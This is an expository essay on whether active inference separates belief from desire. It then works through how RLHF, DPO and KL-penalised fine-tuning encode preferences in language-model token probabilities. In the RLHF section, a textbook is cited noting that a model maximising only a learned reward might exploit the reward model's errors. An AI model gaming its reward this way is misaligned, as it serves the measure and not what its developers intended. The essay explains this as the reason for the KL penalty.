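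Familiarity probably does shape what people like, and Sajid, Tigas and colleagues mention kleptomania as a case where learned preferences work against a person's other goals. So the rule may describe some habits. They also say the method's main drawback is that a designer who gives up the reward signal loses the only clear way to tell the agent what to do. They would not use it in a self-driving car.

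### One rule or two

Junker and colleagues make the same criticism with an imaginary diner in an Italian village who orders at random from the only menu and keeps a tally. By chance, spaghetti gets slightly ahead, so the diner orders it more often, which puts it further ahead. Eventually the diner concludes that it is a spaghetti lover and eats nothing else for the rest of its life. Real diners can tell from one bite that they dislike a dish, and they get tired of dishes they like. Some aversions, such as the aversion to pain, don't depend on a tally.

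They conclude that if preferences are prior beliefs that the agent updates like any others, its preferences and expectations will respond to the same evidence and converge, so the diner will both like and expect spaghetti. Such an agent cannot come to like one thing while expecting another, and the problems of the older encoding return, even though preferences have their own matrix. If the agent can instead revise its preferences independently, it needs a separate rule for learning values, and the theory no longer explains everything by one kind of updating. They see no obstacle to borrowing such a rule from reinforcement learning except the ambition to do without one.

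A defender might try to keep the single rule by choosing suitable starting counts. Suppose the agent in the blue world starts with preference counts of 9 for red and 1 for blue. After 90 sightings of blue, its preferred probability for red has dropped from 0.9 to 9/100, or 0.09, so it has lost its taste for red. If it starts with 9,000 and 1,000 instead, the same sightings lower the probability only to 0.89, and it can go on liking red while expecting blue for a very long time. But with counts that large, one bad oyster could not put the agent off oysters. Klein's dilemma therefore returns in the newer encoding once preferences are learned by counting. Whatever the starting counts are, having more of something also never makes the agent like it less.

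Another defence is to give the diner a fixed preference for pleasant tastes and let it learn which dishes have them. This solution worked for the contaminated water, and it explains how one bite can be enough. If the diner also prefers variety, it can even tire of spaghetti. But the modeller has then supplied the preference for pleasant tastes, and the diner learns by counting only how to satisfy it.

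The problem also affects how we explain an agent's mistakes. Wilson and colleagues say that odd behaviour in an active inference agent comes from mistaken beliefs, unusual preferences or a wrong model of the situation. That diagnosis is useful only if an observer can tell a strange preference from a strange belief, which is difficult if the same tally produces both.

Being revised by a separate rule does not by itself make a state a desire. People may revise their opinion of an old friend much more slowly than their opinion of the weather, but both opinions are beliefs. To count as a desire in the sense of Junker and colleagues, a state must also serve as the standard by which the agent compares its options. Sajid, Ball and colleagues' hole-seeking agent has such a standard, but it fails the test of independence because it follows what the agent observes.

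### Signals other than frequency

Researchers have more often given agents preferences than explained how agents acquire them. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) says that identifying people's preferences and building them into models will take considerable research. In 2025, Torresan and colleagues left preference learning to future work and suggested putting a Dirichlet prior on the preferences, which is the counting rule again. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) adds preferences to the agent's model as a separate component and notes that they can be understood as exponentiated rewards. An outcome with a reward 2 higher than another's would then be about 7.4 times as probable in the preference distribution, however rarely it occurs.

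Two other studies from 2026 let preferences change based on something other than how often an outcome occurs. In *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent that dies if it runs too low on food, water or oxygen. The agent uses counts to learn how its bodily signals relate to its needs, but its preference for water rises with its estimate of its own thirst. After ten steps without water, it prefers water more, whereas an agent that learned its preferences by counting outcomes would prefer it less.

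Grimbly and colleagues compared changing preferences with raising precision, which in their study meant making the agent sense its most urgent need more reliably and its other needs less so. With neither, the agent survived for 56% of an episode on average. Higher precision raised this to 83%, changing preferences to 67% and both together to 94%. The result for preferences alone was uncertain enough that there may have been no effect, but on 72 further maps each method improved survival on average. The comparison shows that precision and preference can be separate controls with different effects. It does not directly test the claim in the box by Van de Cruys and colleagues, because precision here is not how firmly a prediction is held.

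Preferences still affected beliefs, even though the two had separate rules. Agents with changing preferences stayed further from death, so they experienced fewer levels of need and learned less about the rest. Their models were slightly better for the levels they visited but worse overall. This is compatible with Lewis's independence, which concerns which values and beliefs can go together, not whether one can influence the other through action. The agent's preference for water rose and fell, but the researchers wrote the rule connecting thirst to water, and the agent could not acquire a new taste.

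The robots in *Optimizing Neurorobot Policy under Limited Demonstration Data through Preference Regret* (Nguyen, Song and colleagues, 2026) come closer to learning what to prefer. Each robot has one model that predicts what will happen and another that predicts the states it should be aiming for. It starts with only five expert demonstrations and adds its own attempts as it practises. It also predicts the rewards for the state it is heading towards and the state it would prefer, and training penalises the gap between them. If the two rewards are 2 and 5, the gap is 3 and the training signal is 2 − 3 = −1, plus a small bonus for uncertainty.

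Nguyen and colleagues train the preference model much like a belief, by reducing the KL divergence between its predictions and its later estimates. But the preference model learns only from states that belonged to successful attempts, which are marked 1, while the rest are marked 0. Without the marker, it would also learn from failures, and the robot could come to prefer whatever it usually does, like the agent in the hole.

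## Whether rewriting value as probability removes desire

Reinforcement learning gives an agent rewards, and the newer kind of active inference gives it a preference distribution, but one formula turns rewards into preferred probabilities:

P(o|C) = exp(r(o)/β) / Z

Here r(o) is the reward for an outcome, and Z is the sum of exp(r(o)/β) over all outcomes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The temperature, β, sets how sharply the distribution favours better outcomes. Taking logarithms gives:

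ln P(o|C) = r(o)/β − ln Z

Because ln Z is the same for every outcome, a log-preference is just a reward in different units, plus a constant.

The agent in the red and blue rooms gave red a preferred probability of 0.9 and blue 0.1. If β is 1, rewards of 2.2 for red and 0 for blue produce these numbers, and so do rewards of 102.2 and 100. Moving led to red with a probability of 0.6 and staying with 0.05, so their average rewards are 1.32 and 0.11. Their average log-preferences are −0.98 and −2.19. The difference is 1.21 either way, so an agent that compares only these averages will make the same choice whichever numbers it uses. (Expected free energy also includes a term for information, which the formula does not affect.)

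The formula can help separate how much a person cares about a reward from how confident she is that her plans will work. Someone may care a great deal about winning £10 and still doubt every plan for getting it. *A formal model of interpersonal inference* uses a version of the formula in which β multiplies the reward, and treats β as the person's sensitivity to reward, separate from her confidence in her plans. Many models of choice mix the two in a single number for how noisy a person's choices are.

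But a preferred probability does not measure how much an agent wants something. If the building also had green rooms and the agent liked green as much as red, the preferred probability of red would fall from 0.9 to 0.47, even though the agent would like red just as much as before. Only the ratios between the outcomes' probabilities would stay the same.

The formula also doesn't determine whether a number represents a belief or a desire. Suppose a diner rates soup 3, fish 2 and stew 1. With β at 1, the formula turns these ratings into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These are probabilities in the mathematical sense, but they need not match what the diner expects to eat, since the diner may know that the kitchen has only stew left. Applied in reverse, the formula turns a forecaster's 0.8 probability of rain into a reward 1.39 higher for rain than for dry weather, even though she may want it to stay dry.

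*The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution* argues that either probabilities or utilities can describe both perception and goals, so what matters is how an agent combines its predictions and goals when it acts. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes active inference as needing no explicit reward function. Its model has none, but uses a distribution of preferred future observations instead.

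### Control as inference

Reinforcement learning researchers use the same exponential without treating rewards as predictions of what will happen. Levine (2018) explains this approach, called control as inference, in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. The agent has a model of where its actions lead, and the modeller adds a variable that records whether each step was optimal. The probability that a step was optimal is exp(r), where r is the reward for that step. The agent then assumes that every step was optimal and infers which actions it probably took.

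For exp(r) to be a probability, no reward can be above zero, so the modeller can subtract the highest reward from all of them. In the red and blue building, red then has a reward of 0 and blue −2.2, which makes seeing red optimal with probability 1 and seeing blue optimal with probability 0.111:

moving: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.111 = 0.644

staying: 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.111 = 0.155

If the agent starts out equally likely to move or stay, Bayes' rule gives moving a probability of 0.644 / (0.644 + 0.155), or 0.81. The reward has affected the agent's choice, but the probability that moving leads to red is still 0.6 in the model.

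This separation breaks down easily. If the agent assumes that its move was optimal, it should also infer a probability of 0.6 / 0.644, or about 0.93, that the door led to a red room. Levine shows that agents that plan this way take foolish risks. Suppose a safe action always has a reward of −3, while a gamble has a 10% chance of 0 and a 90% chance of −20. The gamble is optimal with probability about 0.1 and the safe action with probability about 0.05, so the agent gambles two times in three.

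Levine's remedy is to hold the agent's predictions about the world fixed, so that assuming success can change only its actions. The agent then compares the average rewards, −18 and −3, and almost always chooses the safe option. Levine was trying to build good controllers, not to defend Hume's distinction between belief and desire, but still had to prevent the agent's goals from changing its predictions.

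The added variable need not stand for a belief either. Levine points out that a modeller can delete it and instead multiply the probability of each possible course of events by exp(r), with the same results. Including the variable therefore doesn't imply that the agent believes it is behaving optimally.

In *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) found that the two approaches differ mainly in where they encode value. Active inference biases the agent's model towards preferred observations, whereas control as inference keeps the model accurate and adds the optimality variable. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* likewise says that active inference encodes goals "through priors" and control as inference encodes them "through conditioning".

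Millidge and Seth's team describe active inference as "contaminating" an accurate model with value. They say the agent loses a degree of freedom because the part of the model that handles observations must also represent value. But an active inference agent seeks out useful information, while an agent that keeps value separate from its model explores only at random.

"Contaminating" is a fair description of an agent that has only the biased model. It is less fair to the agent with separate matrices because, as with Levine's corrected agent, wanting an outcome does not make that agent expect it more.

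*Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) starts from optimal control, where engineers usually specify costs, and derives a formulation equivalent to active inference. If researchers can reach the same equations from either costs or prior beliefs, the equations cannot show that costs are beliefs.

### The desert landscape

Friston has sometimes drawn a much stronger conclusion, called the desert landscape, that value, reward and desire have no place. *Folk Psychology and the Bayesian Brain* (Dewhurst 2017) quotes the claim in a 2011 paper by Friston and others that active inference "does not invoke any 'desired consequences'". It also quotes Clark's later description of a world where expectations have replaced "value functions, costs, reward signals, and perhaps even desires".

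On this view, a woman goes to the fridge because her brain predicts that she will be eating chocolate, not because she wants it. As Dewhurst explains it, her desire then seems to be only a feeling that goes along with the process.

Treating goals as prior beliefs is attractive because a single kind of state would explain both perception and action. Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues also present expected utility as a natural consequence of minimising free energy. But renaming rewards doesn't by itself make a theory simpler, because a modeller still has to specify how strongly the agent in the red and blue rooms favours red. This takes one number, whether the modeller writes it as a reward difference of 2.2 or a preferred probability of 0.9.

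Replacing desires with predictions would really simplify the theory if an agent's ordinary expectations were enough to determine what it favours. Friston suggested something like this in 2010, when he described value as inversely proportional to surprise. Hemmatian, Varshney and colleagues (2024), in *The utilitarian brain*, argue that this cannot explain many ordinary decisions. A student who expects to fail an exam may study anyway, in case she passes. People have also died for political causes that they knew were hopeless.

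Their example of cancer screening is more precise, because it involves two kinds of mistake. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 people have cancer. One test misses 20 of them and gives 99 healthy people a false alarm, while another misses one and gives 1,980 false alarms. An agent that wanted to make as few errors as possible would choose the first, which is wrong 119 times instead of 1,981. Most people would choose the second, because a missed cancer can kill and a false alarm usually leads only to further tests. Scientists usually make the opposite choice in research, limiting false positives to 5% but accepting that they may miss up to 20% of real effects, because they think a false discovery wastes more effort.

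A preference distribution can represent the choice of test. If a missed cancer is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm and β is 1, the preferred probability of a miss is less than 1 in 10⁴³⁴. If β is 100, it is about 1 in 44,000. Both distributions rank the tests in the same order by average log-preference, so we cannot tell from the choice of test which distribution is right. A doctor's belief about how often the test will miss a cancer cannot vary in this way, and she can check it against the records.

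Hemmatian and colleagues exclude models with an independent preference distribution from their critique because those models don't try to reduce value to expectation. They propose a model in which information and utility have separate weights that experimenters could estimate, though they leave the details and the tests to later work. Their case against the 2010 claim seems strong, but it mostly doesn't apply to the newer encoding.

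### Desire at the psychological level

Smith and colleagues accept that the mathematics has no term for desire, but argue that some of its terms play the same role. They distinguish models of movement, which need not include desires, from models of decisions, which do. In the decision models, they identify terms that correspond to what an agent desires and how strongly.

On their account, the agent in the red and blue building example would desire red. The strength of that desire would depend on how far the distribution favours red over blue, here by a factor of nine. The agent's forecasts of what it will see would be its beliefs, and the policy it settles on would be close to an intention. All of these count as beliefs in the mathematics, but only in the technical sense of the word.

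They also simulated an agent that left a dark room for different reasons. In everyday language, we might say in each case that the agent wanted to leave, but the model distinguishes a drive to find things out from a drive for reward. Here the mathematics adds to ordinary psychology instead of replacing it. A woman might open the door because she likes light or because she wonders what is outside, and switching on a lamp would satisfy only the first desire.

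Their reply works well against the desert landscape view. A gas can be hot even if the equation for the average energy of its molecules has no term for temperature. Similarly, calling every distribution in the equations a belief does not remove desires. But the reply shows only that these models include something like desire, not that the brain has a separate store of preferences. It also leaves the models of movement without desires, so it does not resolve Yon and colleagues' problem about adjusting a reach while making it.

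Dewhurst defends everyday psychology differently. He thinks the brain's predictions match ordinary beliefs poorly, because the predictions come in degrees and often concern details such as edges and changes in light. They also guide action, which makes it hard to separate beliefs from desires inside the brain. But he argues that people who talk about beliefs and desires were never describing processes inside the brain. If a woman sees a hungry colleague walk to the fridge where he left chocolate, she can predict what he will do without knowing how his brain works.

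Dewhurst holds that desires are real but that we should not look for them inside people's heads. On this view, almost nothing that neuroscientists might discover would undermine ordinary talk about desire. But the charge that active inference confuses belief with desire is partly about how the brain works. Dewhurst's view can explain why we say that someone reaching for a mug wants it, but not how her brain distinguishes her aim from the position of her hand.

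### Behaving as if

The free energy principle also supports the desert landscape, unless the principle means only that things behave as if they minimised free energy. Junker and colleagues point out that, on that reading, the same description could fit rocks, oil drops and humans, even though their mechanisms are completely different. They cite a 2022 paper by Williams, who argues that the principle does not constrain how we explain the survival of such systems.

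Friston's own account of "as if" gives some support to this reading. In *The Physics of ‘As If’*, a commentary on a 2025 book by Kirchhoff, he writes that the phrase refers to a mathematical equivalence with more than one possible interpretation. He compares it to describing the moon as a sphere that has only a position and a velocity. That description is exact for an astronomer tracking the moon's path, but someone who wants to land there also needs to know where the craters are.

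Friston uses the comparison to defend the claim that the brain makes inferences. He argues that this description can be exact at a suitable scale and that it justifies talking about the brain's functions and purposes. But the moon has craters even if an astronomer's description leaves them out. Similarly, even an exact description of the brain that leaves out desires would not show that a more detailed one could do without them.

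On the as-if reading, though, the principle applies equally to a rock and a hungry person, so it cannot by itself explain why only the person goes to the fridge. Smith and colleagues suggest that other systems covered by the principle may have partial counterparts of desire, or "as if" desires. Describing an oil drop this way may be convenient, but it gives us no reason to think the drop wants anything. Researchers have to study people to find out whether people have separate states for what they expect and what they want.

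### Probability and utility in the brain

Belief and desire are hard to tell apart in brain recordings. In 2012, Gershman and Daw questioned whether the brain separates probability from utility as neatly as decision theory does. *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice can mimic predictions of utility-stage models* explains that part of the difficulty is statistical. If the value of an offer is the product of two quantities, a signal that tracks the value will also correlate with each quantity.

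Suppose a neuron responds to the chance of winning multiplied by the size of the prize. Researchers record its response to four offers:

| Chance of winning | Prize | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | £1 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | £1 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | £4 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | £4 | 3.2 |

The average response is 0.5 when the chance is low and 2.0 when it is high, so the neuron seems to track probability. But the average is also 0.5 for the small prize and 2.0 for the large one, so the neuron seems to track reward equally well. A researcher who made only one of these comparisons could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

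*How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes* reviews other brain-imaging studies that examined responses to the size of a reward and to its probability separately. Imaging has also linked the combined value of a gamble to the striatum, deep in the brain, and to an area behind the forehead. This is some evidence that the brain handles probability and reward separately before combining them, but a correlation in one brain area does not show what the rest of the brain uses the signal for.

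*Prefrontal mechanisms combining rewards and beliefs in human decision-making* compared models of choice more directly. The results fit better with a model in which beliefs about which option paid off most often and expectations about rewards influenced choices independently than with one in which people maximised expected utility using distorted probabilities. People at first seemed to follow the expected utility model, but a closer look at their choices contradicted it, and the researchers found no sign of the distorted probabilities in the brain. The brain also seemed to treat beliefs about which option paid off most often partly as values. This fits poorly with the simplest version of decision theory, in which people multiply a pure probability by a pure utility. The results don't support the desert landscape either, because rewards still had their own influence on choices.

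### Changing what is likely and what is valued

A clearer test changes only what is likely or only what is valued. Suppose a woman plays a game in which red rooms pay £10 and blue rooms pay nothing. Before entering each room, she bets on its colour, and a correct guess pays the same for either colour. Her bets show what she expects, and the amount she would pay to enter a room she knows is red shows how much she values it.

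The experimenters first change the door so it leads to a red room 20% of the time instead of 60%. Once she has learned this, she should bet on blue, but still pay as much as before for a room she knows is red. Then they restore the door and reduce the payment for red to £1. She should go back to betting on red, but pay much less to enter a red room. The experimenters have to choose the door for her, because otherwise she might see more red just by going where she wants.

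If a single state represented both expectation and value, measures of the two should move together. A person would value an outcome less when it became rarer and expect it less often when it paid less. A small overlap would not settle the question, since people tend to overestimate the chance of good outcomes even if their beliefs and desires are separate. On Smith and colleagues' view, probability and payoff should have largely separate effects in decisions, though not necessarily in reflexes. The as-if reading is compatible with either result because it does not specify the mechanism.

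In similar experiments with animals, psychologists train a rat to press a lever for food pellets, then make it ill after it eats the same pellets away from the lever. When the rat returns to the lever, no pellets arrive, so it cannot learn anything new about what pressing does. Rats with moderate training typically press less, but those trained for much longer often keep pressing out of habit.

A defender of the desert landscape could say that the illness changed the rat's prediction that it would eat the pellets. But the rat still predicts that the lever delivers pellets. The defender therefore needs two predictions that can change separately, and the one about eating changes when a desire for the pellets would.

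## How fine-tuning puts preferences into a language model's token probabilities

Developers design the training of language models, so it is easier to trace how a preference gets into a model's probabilities than how one gets into a rat's brain. Pretraining only teaches the model to predict text.

Suppose a question appears many times in the training text, followed by answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30%. (An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, but A and B can be single tokens here.) A model that gives B a probability of 0.3 has an average surprise of 0.61, while one that gives it 0.76 averages 1.08. A probability of 0.3 gives the lowest average surprise, so pretraining moves the model towards the actual frequency. If B had been more common in the text, the model would have learned to give it a higher probability, which is how a belief should behave.

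This belief is about what people write, which may be neither true nor helpful. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people share. Developers may want a model to represent the misconception, but they don't want the model to assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

### Adding a reward

The usual way to change what a model says is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers. This is still prediction, but of text they have chosen, and the result usually serves as the reference model. People then compare pairs of answers, and the developers train a separate network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. If B scores 1 more than A, the standard formula implies that people prefer B in 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or 73%,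 of comparisons. Finally, the developers train the language model to maximise:

average reward − β KL[tuned model ‖ reference model]

Here β sets how strongly the model is penalised for moving away from the reference model. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model that maximised only the learned reward might exploit the reward model's errors. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty keeps answers varied.

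The best distribution under this objective has a simple form. Moving a little probability to an answer y changes the objective at a rate of r(y) − β ln[p(y)/p_ref(y)] − β, where p is the tuned probability and p_ref the reference probability. At the optimum, this rate must be the same for every answer, because otherwise the model could do better by moving probability from an answer with a lower rate to one with a higher rate. Solving for p(y) gives:

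p(y) = p_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Without p_ref(y), this is the same formula that turned rewards into a preference distribution.

Suppose A and B have reference probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and rewards of 0 and 1, and β is 0.5:

A: 0.7 × e^0 = 0.70

B: 0.3 × e^2 = 2.22

The tuned probability of B is 2.22 / 2.92, or 0.76. The objective is lower if the model stays at 0.3 or always answers B:

| Probability of B | Average reward | Penalty | Objective |
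|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

A second model, trained only to predict text in which B follows the question 76% of the time, would give the same output, and its 0.76 would be a forecast of that text. The tuned model's 0.76 is neither the frequency of B in its pretraining text, which is 30%, nor the share of comparisons in which people prefer B. That share is close, at 73%, but if the developers had set β to 1, the same human preferences would have produced a probability of 0.54.

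### Recovering the reward

Someone who has the reference model can work backwards. Rearranging the formula gives:

r(y) = β ln[p(y)/p_ref(y)] + β ln Z

The first term is 0.5 × ln(0.76/0.3) = 0.46 for B and 0.5 × ln(0.24/0.7) = −0.54 for A. The second term is the same for both, so the reward difference is 0.46 + 0.54 = 1, as it should be. Researchers call the first term the model's implicit reward.

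Without the reference model, we can infer very little about the reward from B's tuned probability of 0.76. If the reference probability of B had been 0.5, a reward difference of 0.58 in B's favour would have produced that result. If it had been 0.9, the reward must have favoured A by 0.52. An answer can therefore have a high tuned probability even though training made it less likely.

Rafailov and colleagues' method, direct preference optimisation, uses the implicit reward to train a language model without a separate reward model. It adjusts the language model itself to fit people's choices between pairs of answers. At the start, the model is identical to its reference, so the implied rate at which people prefer B is 50%. Training raises B's probability relative to A's until the implied rate matches people's choices, here 73%. Rafailov and colleagues write that the network "represents both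 the language model and the (implicit) reward".

Working out the reward requires comparing the fine-tuned model with the original, because the preference is in the difference between their token probabilities. The fine-tuned model on its own still sounds like the single state for belief and desire that Van de Cruys and colleagues defended.

Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* that this difference can be more useful than the tuned probabilities. After reinforcement learning, their small model scored 51.3% on a mathematics competition, while a larger model already scored 56.7%. Training the larger model to imitate the small one lowered its score to about 50%. Rewarding it instead for tokens that reinforcement learning had made the small model more likely to produce raised its score to 63.1%. The small model's probabilities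 reflected both what it had learned from reinforcement learning and its own limitations, and comparing them with its probabilities before that training removed much of the effect of those limitations.

Even with both versions of a model, Feng and colleagues could not recover β. In the example, the log-ratios for A and B differ by 2, which could come from a reward difference of 1 with a β of 0.5 or a difference of 10 with a β of 5. Comparing the two versions shows which answers training favoured, but not how large the original rewards were.

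A language model's token probabilities can also always be interpreted in terms of reward, just as the forecaster's 0.8 probability of rain could. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that every language model is optimal for some reward function, if the objective also includes a bonus for varied output. This includes models never trained on a reward, such as the second model in the example.

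### Reward as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the same formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior and the tuned model is the posterior. As in control as inference, the exponentiated reward gives the probability of the evidence, here "this is a good answer": 1 for B and e^(−2), or 0.135, for A. The posterior probability of B is then:

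0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.135) = 0.76

On this interpretation, the fine-tuned model's probabilities are beliefs about which answer follows, given that the answer is good. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise describes the fine-tuned model as the pretrained model updated on the reward.

The arithmetic is correct, but the evidence is unusual. The woman who found milk in the fridge had evidence about her flatmate's shopping whether or not she wanted milk. The developers assume, rather than observe, that the model's next answer will be good, and they choose β, which determines how strong the evidence is. If they start to prefer shorter answers, the evidence changes even though the facts that the answers describe have not. In this respect, the tuned probability is more like a desire, although the desire may be the developers' rather than the model's.

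The distinction is less clear when the reward depends on whether an answer is correct. If training raises a model's probability of answering a sum correctly from 0.3 to 0.76, the model may have learned some arithmetic, or it may have become more likely to give an answer it could already work out. Either change would produce the same output probability.

Korbak and colleagues also argued that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning. Maximising reward alone should make a model produce only its highest-scoring text, and researchers had seen models become repetitive and less fluent. Methods that brought the model closer to a target distribution without reinforcement learning worked well. They preferred frameworks such as active inference, which treat the agent as a generative model rather than a rule for choosing the best action. Their argument centred on the KL penalty, which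 many developers have since dropped.

### Training without the penalty

Developers most often weaken or remove the penalty when a program can check the answers. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes removing it as common practice and reports that this caused neither over-optimisation nor instability. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the penalty in its objective but varies its strength by subject, and reports that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. *Learn from the Gap* (September 2026) notes that many recent methods omit the penalty because they already limit the size of each update.

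*Deep Reinforcement Learning* still presents the penalty as typical when the reward comes from a model of human preferences. *CARE-RFT* (2026) found that the penalty helps preserve factual accuracy but limits gains in reasoning. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) recommends keeping it for stability and variety, while periodically replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the model being trained.

If developers replace the reference model between rounds of training, comparing the final model only with its latest reference misses the first round's contribution. In the example, B has a probability of 0.76 after one round. If the developers make that model the new reference and repeat the training with the same reward, B rises to 0.96, the same result as a single round from the original reference with half the penalty (a β of 0.25).

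Even with a fixed reference, the formula may hold only roughly. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that some common ways of estimating the penalty bias training. One still trained models stably, while another made training collapse partly or completely. Some developers limit the change in other ways, such as stopping training early, but *Conditioning Predictive Models* expresses doubt that the exact Bayesian result applies then.

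As β falls, the reward increasingly outweighs the reference probability. At a β of 0.1, the probability of B reaches 0.9999. Without the penalty, the optimal model always answers B, whether B's reward is higher by 1 or by 0.01. The tuned probability then shows which answer had the higher reward, but no longer by how much.

When several answers earn the same reward, reward alone doesn't determine how often the model should give each one. Suppose B can be worded in two ways, with reference probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, and both earn a reward of 1. Without a penalty, every split between them earns the same average reward. With a tiny penalty, the ideal tuned model would use the first two thirds of the time and the second one third, which keeps their original ratio.

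*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that, in its model of training, the policy then collapses onto the correct strategies that were most likely at the start. If the first wording ends up at 0.99 and the second at 0.01, their log-ratios to the reference differ by 3.9. Anyone who read that difference as an implicit reward would conclude that training strongly favoured the first wording, although both earned the same reward.

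A very small penalty may not prevent this. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) compares candidate distributions over five possible outputs, three of them correct. One candidate is correct 93% of the time and stays close to the original balance among the correct outputs. Another is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. When the penalty weight β is below about 0.06, the second candidate scores higher on the objective. An ideal model would always be correct and keep the original balance, but real networks usually cannot represent that distribution exactly.

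*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing the final stage of mixed reinforcement learning with distillation. The developers still train specialist models with reinforcement learning, but they then train a final model to match the token probabilities of more than ten specialists on text that the final model generates. Its probabilities are therefore partly forecasts of what the specialists would write, and it acquires their preferences by imitation.

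A model trained by such distillation is not a pure predictor. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) shows that the distillation is mathematically the same as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the reward is the log-ratio between the teacher's probabilities and those of a reference model. This holds for any reference model that gives every token nonzero probability. The same training can therefore be described as either imitation or reward maximisation, so we cannot tell from the method's name whether the resulting probabilities are beliefs or preferences.

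### The counterpart in active inference

In active inference, a preference distribution covers what an agent will observe, while the probability of a policy concerns what it will do. A language model acts when it prints a token. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) treat the text so far as the state, each possible next token as an action, and adding that token to the text as the action's result. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, similarly call every token in a conversation a "micro-action".

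The model next reads the token it printed, so the token is also an observation. In the red and blue building, the agent's probability of moving differed from its forecast of red because moving did not always lead to a red room. But printing B always results in seeing B, so the probability of the action equals the forecast probability of the observation. This makes it easy to mistake a tuned probability for a preference over observations.

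The preference is a separate number from the tuned probability, however. With a β of 0.5, rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B give B a preferred probability of e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88. B's tuned probability is only 0.76 because it also depends on B's reference probability of 0.3.

Some versions of active inference have a counterpart to the reference model too. They give each policy a prior probability, which represents habit, and multiply it by e^(−G), where G is the policy's expected free energy. Suppose an agent has a habit of answering A 70% of the time and prefers to see B with a probability of 0.88. Since the result of printing either answer is certain, G is just the negative logarithm of the answer's preferred probability, and e^(−G) is the preferred probability itself:

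printing A: 0.7 × 0.12 = 0.083

printing B: 0.3 × 0.88 = 0.264

The agent prints B with a probability of 0.264 / 0.347, or 0.76, exactly like the tuned model. This gives a correspondence between the two:

| Language model | Active inference agent | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | Habit | 0.30 |
| Rewards, converted to probabilities | Preference distribution | 0.88 |
| Tuned model | Probability of a policy | 0.76 |

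The tuned probability therefore most closely resembles the probability of a policy. Once training is over, the model's 0.76 determines how often it prints B, and need not be a standard against which the model compares anything. The target that training moves the model towards also gives B 0.76, and someone could argue that this target is the real preference distribution. As Dymetman and Korbak and colleagues point out, maximising reward with a KL penalty is equivalent to reducing the KL divergence between the model and this target. Active inference agents compare their forecasts with their preferences in a similar way, but here the training procedure uses the target as a standard, and the trained model need not.

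The tuned model also produces this probability differently from an agent that calculates G. In *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action*, Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2022) survey active inference agents built with neural networks. Comparing policies takes a lot of computation, so some agents learn to reuse earlier calculations when choosing actions, which Mazzaglia and colleagues connect with habit formation. A tuned language model similarly calculates next-token probabilities directly from the text so far, without using the reward model.

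If the developers later decide that A is the better answer, the model will still give B a probability of 0.76 until they retrain it or change its instructions. In this way it resembles the overtrained rats that kept pressing the lever after the food had made them ill. An agent with an explicit preference distribution would change its choice as soon as its preferences changed. So the tuned probability equals a policy probability, but the model produces it more as a habit.

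This habit is much more flexible than a rat's, since a user can often change the answer by asking for something different. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and may compare several options. The probability of each token could still come from a habit while the whole passage works more like planning. *DeepSeek-V4* describes training in which the same network writes answers and judges them. A standard for good answers could therefore remain in the network, although the probability of writing an answer and the judgement of that answer are still different outputs.

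### Measuring agency

Wilson and colleagues propose a way to study agency in AI systems, including those that do not use active inference. They borrow it from psychiatry, where researchers build simulated agents that reproduce a disorder's symptoms and look for the settings that explain those symptoms.

Wilson and colleagues simulate an agent in a T-shaped maze, with cheese in one arm and a shock in the other. The agent does not know which arm has the cheese, and it cannot leave an arm once it enters. It can first visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Wilson and colleagues measure the agent's empowerment, the maximum amount of information that its next action could carry about its next observation, according to its own beliefs.

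At the start, empowerment is 1 bit because the agent has two distinct options: visit the cue or enter an arm. Left and right count as one option because both offer the same even chance of cheese or shock. In either arm, empowerment is 0 bits because the agent's actions make no difference. After the cue, all three actions lead to different observations, so empowerment is log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. An agent that minimises expected free energy visits the cue first, so it gains control by gathering information.

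Wilson and colleagues did not test a language model, and their measure would be hard to apply to one. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens receives each token it prints as input, so its empowerment over its own text is log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits, even if the text affects nothing else. Wilson and colleagues had a similar problem with a standard software version of the maze, where the agent also observes its own position. Every action then has a distinct result, so empowerment starts at its maximum.

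One proposal is to count only the observations that the agent has preferences about. This would work for the agent in that proposal, because its preferences are a separate set of numbers. For a fine-tuned language model, researchers would first have to separate the preferences from everything else that affects its token probabilities, and they would need at least a reference model to do that.

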